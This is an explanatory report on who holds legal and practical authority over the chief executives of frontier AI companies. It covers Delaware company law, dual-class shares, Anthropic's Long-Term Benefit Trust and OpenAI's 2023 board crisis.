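# Who should have authority over the chief executives of frontier AI companies: trusts, foundations, golden shares and regulators

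## Who can legally dismiss or overrule the head of an AI company

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their chief executives have a great deal of say over what the labs build and when it goes on sale. For example, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

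In November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. People have argued ever since about who should have authority over someone in his position. Anthropic has set up a trust for this purpose, and OpenAI has a charitable foundation. Other proposals would give this authority to governments, through special shareholdings, or to regulators who could bar an executive from running a company. All of these arrangements add to ordinary company law or try to work around it, so this section begins with that law.

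### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders own a corporation and elect its directors, who have legal charge of the business as a board. The board appoints the chief executive and can normally dismiss him by majority vote at any time. His contract may entitle him to compensation, but usually not to reinstatement. Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive have to elect directors who will dismiss him.

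Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. On a staggered board, a third of the directors come up for election each year, so changing the majority takes two elections. Shareholders can ordinarily remove a sitting director from such a board only for cause, which in practice means serious misconduct.

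Directors and chief executives both owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Judges enforce loyalty more strictly than care. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that informed directors with no personal stake made an honest decision, and it will not ask whether the decision was wise. Such a board can therefore dismiss a brilliant chief executive, or keep a reckless one, with little legal risk.

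### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation code requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company writes into its charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

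The code attaches no weights to the three interests. Section 365 requires directors to balance them, but makes this duty very hard to breach. A director has met it if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that holds back a profitable model for a year because it might be dangerous would meet this test. The same board would very probably also meet it if it released the model over the objections of its safety staff, provided the directors had read the staff's memo and had nothing personal to gain.

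Few people can bring such a case. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, so those people cannot sue. Under section 367 only shareholders can, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made it easier for shareholders to qualify. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation a 2% stake would cost about $30 billion, whereas many modest funds could afford $2 million of shares. They would still face the same forgiving standard in court.

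The public benefit corporation is best understood as a form that permits directors to put the mission before profit but does not require them to. The law scholars Fried and Reiter, concerned for investors, note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that fiduciary duties do not stop those in charge at Anthropic or OpenAI from putting the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, objected in 2025 that directors of the new company would have no duty to put the mission before investors. OpenAI later conceded part of this point. Under its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. On other questions, they balance the mission against other interests, including those of investors.

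Being a public benefit corporation does not change who can dismiss a company's chief executive. A public benefit corporation has the same hierarchy of shareholders, directors and chief executive as any other company.

### Unequal votes, and boards that choose their own successors

Who can dismiss a chief executive also depends on how votes are distributed among shareholders. Many technology companies issue two or more classes of shares, with one vote per share for the public and ten or even twenty for founders. If a founder holds a fraction *x* of all the shares at ten votes each, and everybody else has one vote per share, the founder's votes equal everyone else's when 10*x* = 1 − *x*, or *x* = 1/11. A founder with more than about 9% of the shares can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. At twenty votes per share, the threshold falls below 5%.

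In 2025, 41% of companies listing in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Defenders of unequal voting rights usually argue that founders with secure control can plan for the long term, and Ritter's figures offer some support. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But three years is too short to show what happens if a founder loses his judgment much later and nobody can remove him.

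Anthropic has gone further by separating voting power from ownership. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. But a company that he and his six co-founders own together holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, Lichtenberg reports. The share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. It carries no vote on the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who make up a majority of the board.

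The Trust follows a different tradition, in which a board chooses its own successors. A charity has no shareholders, so when a director retires, the remaining directors commonly pick the replacement. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, are chosen this way, and so are the Trust's trustees. Fried and Reiter call people in this position mission guardians when they can put a company's mission before its investors' profit. They also call them "agents without principals", people who act on society's behalf but answer only to themselves. Anthropic's trustees are a partial exception, because a large enough majority of shareholders can dismiss them.

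Trustees and foundation directors who choose their own successors have some protection from investors, but they are not necessarily independent of the chief executive. Altman is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's founders helped select its first trustees.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Reports that some body "controls" a lab can mean at least four different things.

The simplest form of authority over a chief executive is the power to dismiss them. A majority of the board normally holds this power, and a dismissal takes effect as soon as they vote.

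A body may instead have the power to choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive, as Anthropic's Trust does. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they could not remove him themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and either way the directors would owe their duties to the company and be free to disagree. The power also lapses in practice if its holder neglects to use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. The Trust's directors were then only three of six, short of a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie on any matter where he had no conflict of interest.

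Some bodies can block a particular decision without removing the person who made it. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits. The Foundation must also approve certain acts in writing, including a sale of OpenAI Group's material assets. Blocking is narrower than dismissal and probably easier to use, since delaying a product is less likely to set off a revolt than dismissing a founder. Its weakness is that the chief executive can return the next month with a slightly different plan.

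The weakest of the four powers is the right to advance notice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain important actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. That list does not include dismissing the chief executive or releasing a model. How useful notice is depends on what its holder can do with the time. An attorney general can prepare a lawsuit and trustees can call their directors, but someone with no other power can only object earlier.

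### Who can dismiss whom

xAI is the extreme case. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it, as Fortune (2026) reported in February, and then prepared to list on the stock market. In SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the insiders' Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk holds most of them. He had about 85% of all votes at the time of the filing, by the count in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) expected him to keep more than 82% after the listing.

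The percentages matter less than another clause in the filing, quoted by Axios, under which only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The board of an ordinary company could at least vote to dismiss its chief executive and take the consequences, but SpaceX's board cannot. In their *Letter to SpaceX*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who oversee large public pension funds, called Musk "essentially" unfireable without his own consent and judged the structure more restrictive than Meta's or Alphabet's. A court is also unlikely to help, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation whose bylaws send most shareholder claims either to a new Texas business court or to compulsory arbitration. In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton reads this as meaning that in most cases there will be no lawsuit.

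Meta's board can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he has the power to replace the board. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he holds more than 61% of the votes with 14% of the economic interest, almost exactly what ten votes per share would give him. At the 2026 annual meeting, a proposal on this share structure won 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast at least 61% of the votes, all against the proposal, then more than two-thirds of the other votes supported it.

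At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes, enough to elect the directors under its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. Both sit on the ten-member board listed in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who has no such block of votes to protect him. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no public shareholders of its own, so its head answers to Alphabet's management and can be dismissed like any other senior employee.

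The remaining two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have a body meant to guard the company's mission. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint directors but not the exclusive right to remove them. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they appoint, so the Foundation is less of a second check than an organisation chart would suggest. At Anthropic, the Trust does have a majority, but the founders and employees voting together can overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

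| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Who chooses those people | Can the head stop it with his own votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | A majority of the seven-seat board | The Trust elects four directors; the founders' share decides the other three | No, though he is one of seven founders behind that share |
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | A majority of OpenAI Group's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board, which picks its own successors | No; he has one seat on each board |
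| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management, which answers to Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% of the votes | No |
| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | The board, in law | Zuckerberg, with more than 61% of the votes | Yes, by replacing the directors |
| xAI, within SpaceX (Elon Musk) | Only a majority of Class B votes | Nobody; Musk holds that majority | Yes, directly |

At Meta and SpaceX, no body inside the company can act against the chief executive's will. At Alphabet, two founders can, and they answer to no one for how they use that power. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a board majority chosen by someone other than the founders, and of those two boards, only OpenAI's has ever tried to dismiss a chief executive. The directors who voted Altman out in 2023 had the legal power to do so, but their decision was reversed because employees threatened to leave and investors took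 his side. Company law has no remedy for either kind of pressure.

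## How staff and investors reversed OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had about as much legal freedom as a board can have. A nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. No investor could vote the directors out, and even Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told investors about its nonprofit mission in their contracts and advised them on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

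### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain OpenAI's president. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for Altman's dismissal, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

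Much of what the directors had left out of their public explanation emerged in testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that the directors had acted because of a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, rather than any single incident, Fortune (2026) reported.

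Microsoft had no warning of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, according to The Wealth Advisor. He asked the directors for specifics but never got a full explanation. He suspected jealousy and called the episode "amateur city". Courthouse News reports that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman himself, partly to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI or founding a rival.

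Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return while the board looked for a way to do without him. Murati sided with Altman, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. In testimony reported by Arise News, Sutskever confirmed that the board had also explored a merger with Anthropic and said he had not been enthusiastic about it.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, and offered to take other OpenAI staff into a new subsidiary. Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Also on Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 700 of 770 signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the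 dismissal three days earlier. According to CTech, he testified that he had feared "the company would be destroyed" otherwise.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

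The directors reinstated Altman even though no court had ruled against them and nobody had outvoted them. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reports. If the board had refused to reinstate him, it would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff. The people who knew how to build its models would have continued that work at Microsoft, outside the authority of any nonprofit board.

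### Why the threat was believable

An employee who threatens to quit alone risks a salary and unvested shares, and the employer can usually find a replacement. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. OpenAI's staff could have kept the same boss and colleagues and done much the same work, with plenty of computing power. The $29 billion was about a third of what investors then thought all of OpenAI was worth. California law also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so few employees would have had to wait before joining Microsoft.

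Each signature also gave other employees more reason to sign. An employee could sensibly stay if 50 colleagues signed such a letter, but if 500 signed, staying would mean working for a company that might fail within weeks. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who think the bank is sound still withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to. Sutskever's signature is the best evidence that this happened at OpenAI. He knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, but he said he signed because the company would otherwise collapse.

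The board had also given employees little reason to side with it against a chief executive they knew, because it accused Altman without giving details. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says the directors had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives or employees that he should go. On Friday the board declared its "utmost confidence" in Murati as interim chief executive, but by Monday it had replaced her with an outsider who had no following among the researchers.

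Staff have a workforce veto when they can, in practice, reverse a decision by threatening to leave together. Investors have a veto when they can reverse a decision by withholding money, even if they have no vote. At OpenAI these vetoes were hard to separate, because Microsoft was an investor, a possible employer for the staff and the supplier of the company's computing power. *Amoral Drift* notes that much of Microsoft's investment probably took the form of cloud credits, and quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

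Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Musk was seeking damages from Microsoft as well as OpenAI, so Nadella had a motive to play down his part. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella also spoke of helping Altman return to the leadership. But his denial may well be accurate. He didn't need to demand anything, because once Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, the directors could see that they risked losing them if Altman didn't return.

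### The share sale and the "superstakeholders"

OpenAI's staff also had money at stake that week. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Because OpenAI was private, its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange, and they had had few chances to cash out. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of employee share sales and considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, according to press reports cited in *Amoral Drift*. Once Altman returned, the sale was "back on track", a person familiar with it told The Information.

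If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, the 770 of them would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The true average was probably lower, since other holders could sell too. The sale closed in February 2024 at a reported valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

Altman's dismissal put a large pending payout in doubt, and his return revived it. The record does not show why anyone signed the letter, since loyalty to Altman, anger at the directors and fear for the company would also have been reasons to sign. The money probably made many of the signers readier to sign, but nobody has measured by how much.

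*Amoral Drift* builds a wider theory on this episode. Its title is a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder who plans to run a company more ruthlessly can offer more for its shares. Even small shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because each knows that one sale will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control then adopt the ruthless strategy before a bidder can.

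OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening their shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that they misjudged where the pressure would come from. The companies had also given large stakes in future profits to employees with rare skills and to the suppliers of their computing power. *Amoral Drift* calls these groups "superstakeholders". They share shareholders' interest in profit but, unlike ordinary shareholders, can also bring the company to a halt.

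This explains why a board with no shareholders above it could still give way to people who wanted the company to make money. But the chapter says it can "only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI, and it probably puts too much weight on equity. It contrasts employees paid in shares, who tolerate risk, with employees on salaries alone, who prefer a stable employer. Yet salaried staff would also have had good reason to resist a dismissal that threatened to destroy their employer within a week. Sutskever does not fit the theory neatly either. His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, and he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

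One of the two remedies the chapter considers is to make the number of shares employees receive depend on meeting safety goals, usually over three years. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. According to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's Trust would be the most trustworthy judge. Three years is also a short time if the worst harms are decades away, but few people would take a job that delayed their pay for that long.

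Alternatively, the lab could pay its staff in cash, raised by selling bonds to investors who care about its mission. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the lab meets its social goals. Another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such investors. Finding enough of them looks even harder now than in 2025, given how much money labs raise. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026.

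### Taking away a vote does not stop anyone leaving

Even if a lab solved the pay problem, its staff could still resign and its investors could still decline to put in more money. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of pressure "exit", as opposed to "voice", which means trying to change an organisation from inside by protesting or voting. Company law is largely about voice. A charter can give one group a majority of the board and leave another with no votes, but it cannot make researchers keep working. American courts will not order them to either, although they may award damages for a broken contract.

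The share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that voting power and practical influence can differ widely. Strategic business partners hold most of its Class N shares, which carry almost no votes. But Anthropic depends on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the computing power that runs its models, and a partner without a vote can still refuse to sign the next contract.

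Anthropic's Trust would face this problem if the directors it elects dismissed Dario Amodei. The dismissal would be valid, but rival labs would start trying to recruit his staff the same day. Anthropic's employees could also oppose the dismissal formally, by voting with the founders to overrule the Trust.

A government with a golden share, a special share that carries a veto or a right to appoint directors, could resist pressure from investors more easily than a private board. If investors refused to fund the company under a new chief executive, the treasury could lend it money. But a government cannot replace several hundred specialists, and some of them might take their knowledge abroad, which would probably worry ministers more than it would a private board.

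Unlike OpenAI's directors, a regulator can issue orders that cover every company in the country. If it found a chief executive unfit to run a lab, no domestic rival could give him the same job, and staff could not follow him there, though they could still resign in protest. The regulator would also hear from customers. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and many of them would want to know whether their software would keep working.

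The threat can also work without anyone making it. Directors who remember 2023 may decide that they could never make a dismissal last, and so never vote on one. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish such a board from one that was content with its chief executive.

### What would weaken the threat

OpenAI's directors could have published a detailed account of their reasons on the Friday they dismissed Altman. This would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty, and might have dissuaded some of the letter's early signers. But Altman might have sued, and the account might have exposed colleagues who had confided in the directors. Reasons also matter less once a walkout is under way. Sutskever, for example, signed the letter even though he had the evidence.

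Telling Microsoft in advance would have involved a similar trade-off. With a week's notice, Nadella could have prepared Microsoft's customers for the change and perhaps agreed to support it. He could also have told Altman, who would then have had time to rally staff and investors before the vote. Secrecy prevented that, but it left the directors without allies after the vote.

A prepared successor would probably have helped more. Murati was well qualified, but the board needed someone who knew the reasons for the dismissal, accepted them and would stay in the job when colleagues objected. Sounding out a candidate in the middle of a crisis risks a leak. A board can lower that risk by agreeing on an emergency successor every year, so that the conversation doesn't suggest a dismissal is planned. This would be particularly difficult for Anthropic's board because an obvious candidate to replace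 Dario Amodei is his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and chairs the board.

Anthropic's cash mainly weakens investors' power to block a dismissal. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, Tully reports, and its stock market listing was expected to raise about $100 billion more. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of about $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, which implies costs of nearly $15 billion. At that rate the $122 billion would last about four years even if Anthropic had no revenue, so investors who withheld new money to protest a dismissal would have to wait a long time for the company to run short.

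Anthropic's computing commitments, however, make a staff walkout more dangerous. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's cash would cover little more than a quarter of that. The total depends on what is included. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with leased chips, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

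On any of these counts, Anthropic needs fast-growing revenue to pay its bills, but its customers have committed to very little of it. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. If several hundred researchers left and its models fell behind, customers could follow within months, and Anthropic would still owe its computing bills. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX account for at least $390 billion of the cloud commitments. All four develop their own AI models and could offer jobs to Anthropic's researchers, as Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier, could to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

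Rules that bind every rival employer would do the most to weaken a workforce veto. Staff were ready to follow Altman because he could do the same work at Microsoft with no board like OpenAI's above him. Fried and Reiter argue that if one lab gives up a profitable line of work for the sake of its mission, labs without mission guardians will take it up. Those labs can also hire the staff that the first lab loses. If every lab had to meet the same safety standards, and none could appoint an executive whom a regulator had barred, staff would gain much less by moving.

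Labs cannot arrange this by promising not to hire one another's staff, because American antitrust law forbids such agreements. It would take legislation, which would not apply abroad.

### The staff may have been right

More than 90% of the workforce signed the letter, and they worked with Altman or under managers he had chosen. Three of the four directors who dismissed him did not work at the company. These facts complicate the view that principled directors lost to money. If a small board makes a bad decision, perhaps because of one executive's grievances, a staff revolt may be the only quick way to correct it. A rule that prevented such revolts would also protect boards that had made bad decisions.

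Staff can also oppose a chief executive by leaving. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left in the years after Altman's return. Anyone who wants employees to be free to leave over a reckless chief executive has to accept that they may also use that freedom to support one.

Still, the letter is weak evidence of what the staff thought about the dismissal. They knew a great deal about Altman as a boss but very little about the board's complaint, which concerned his dealings with the directors. They signed openly, while their colleagues were signing and a share sale was at risk. At least one signatory had voted for the dismissal. A secret ballot would have been a much better test if it had been held after the board had published its evidence and investors had promised to complete the share sale whoever was in charge. If nine in ten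 employees had still wanted Altman back, the directors would have had strong grounds to think they had made a mistake.

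## How Anthropic's trust chooses the board and who can overrule it

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in May 2023, six months before OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have good reason to weigh the public interest against profit when a decision would have effects far beyond Anthropic. The worry at the time was mostly about shareholders. Since then the company has grown enormously, listed on the stock market and rewritten its charter. Its founders and employees now matter more to the Trust's position than its investors do.

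### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. They consult Anthropic before choosing a new one, as Anthropic (2026) noted in January when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust.

A one-year term makes it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, because the other trustees can decline to re-elect that person without proving misconduct. A trustee who came into conflict with the company would also need the other trustees' votes to stay for another year.

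Unlike almost everyone else with a say in Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its listing. A trustee who voted to hold back a profitable model would lose no money by doing so.

The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which means its trustees hold their powers for a stated aim and not for named people. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue trustees for neglecting their interests, but this one is meant to benefit humanity, which cannot sue. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical forum post, quotes that sentence,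 and its author admits to not knowing what the sentence means. It most likely means that these shareholders can take the trustees to court for ignoring the agreement, but a member of the public who thinks the trustees too timid cannot sue them.

According to Lichtenberg, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat in late October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Cuéllar is no longer a trustee, so lists that include him are out of date. Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Another of the five, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, became a director of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

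### One share that elects four directors

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created for the Trust alone. At first it let them elect one director. Their portion of the board then grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, with a majority due by 2027. It is now four of seven directors. In September 2026 the Trust's holding went from 1,000 Class T shares to one, but its power didn't change, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class regardless of how many shares are in it.

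The Trust can remove these directors as well as elect them. On the cover of its October 2026 filing, Anthropic describes them as a majority of the *authorised* members of the board. This keeps opponents from diluting the Trust's majority by adding seats and filling them with allies. If Anthropic enlarged its board to eleven, the Trust should be entitled to at least six seats.

The share carries few other rights. It pays no dividend and has no vote on general shareholder matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, but the Trust has authority over the chief executive only through the directors it elects.

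If most of the trustees believed that Dario Amodei was hiding the dangers of a new model, they could not order him to delay it or hand over the test results. If their four directors investigated and disagreed with them, the trustees would have to find capable people willing to join a famous company's board to dismiss its founder.

Since the listing, Anthropic's trustees would also have to change the board publicly. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to report that a director has left or joined. OpenAI's directors took everyone by surprise in 2023 because they already had the votes. If Anthropic's trustees had to change the board first, Amodei and his staff would probably have days or weeks to organise.

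The trustees' right to advance notice gives them some protection. According to loops' account of the September charter, Anthropic also had to warn them before a majority of its shares changed hands. With enough warning, they could press their directors to vote against a sale, or replace a director who favoured it.

It is less clear who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a board can overrule its chief executive on any business decision. But the directors have to hear about the release in time, and a rule that sent them such decisions automatically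 would ensure that they did.

### Seven seats, one of them empty

According to loops, three groups elected Anthropic's directors before the listing. Common stockholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred stock, the kind that venture capital funds usually buy, chose Yasmin Razavi. The Trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, a software executive, held the Trust's fourth seat until he resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

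The Trust appears to have elected Liddell, although some accounts count Daniela Amodei as one of its directors in his place. The confusion arose because Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment. Common stock had two seats and preferred stock had one, so if the two Amodeis and Razavi filled those, Liddell's seat must have been the Trust's. It would also be odd for the Trust, which is meant to be independent of the founders, to give one of its four seats to a founder who is the company's president.

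With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors have 57% of the votes, which is enough for ordinary business. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. Since 61% of seven is 4.27, the Trust's four directors would have needed a fifth vote or Razavi's consent. An unpublished agreement listed these matters, so outsiders could not tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive. The September 2026 charter no longer contains this rule, though loops thought a separate agreement with investors probably still gave their director some special powers.

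Kreps's departure left the board evenly split between the Trust's three directors and Amodei, his sister and Razavi. Because Amodei, as chief executive, had the tie-breaking vote, those three could have outvoted the Trust's directors on a question such as when to release a model.

Amodei could not have broken the tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he plainly has a conflict of interest there. The result might have depended on whether he stayed in the room. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. Three votes for dismissal would have failed if he had stayed and abstained, with six directors present, but would have been enough if he had left, with five present.

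### What changed when Anthropic listed

The investors who bought shares in Anthropic's stock sale gained no influence over the Trust. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 the day before they began trading, and by the time the sale closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion of them for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

The listed company has five classes of stock, and three of them exist only to carry votes.

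| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the Trust does not elect | No |
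| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Popular AI warns against comparing the founders' 50.1% with the Trust's four seats to see which is bigger, because the two are not parts of the same vote.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake, but Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. Amodei can also vote shares belonging to charities under two irrevocable proxies attached to the filing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These votes may help him on general matters, but they do not affect the election of the Trust's directors.

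Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and board nominations. It relaxes these rules where a single holder can elect most of the board. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, identifies that holder as the Trust, not the founders. Because an independent trust can elect most of its board, Anthropic may have a less independent board than Nasdaq normally requires. The trustees can still elect independent directors, but Nasdaq does not require them to.

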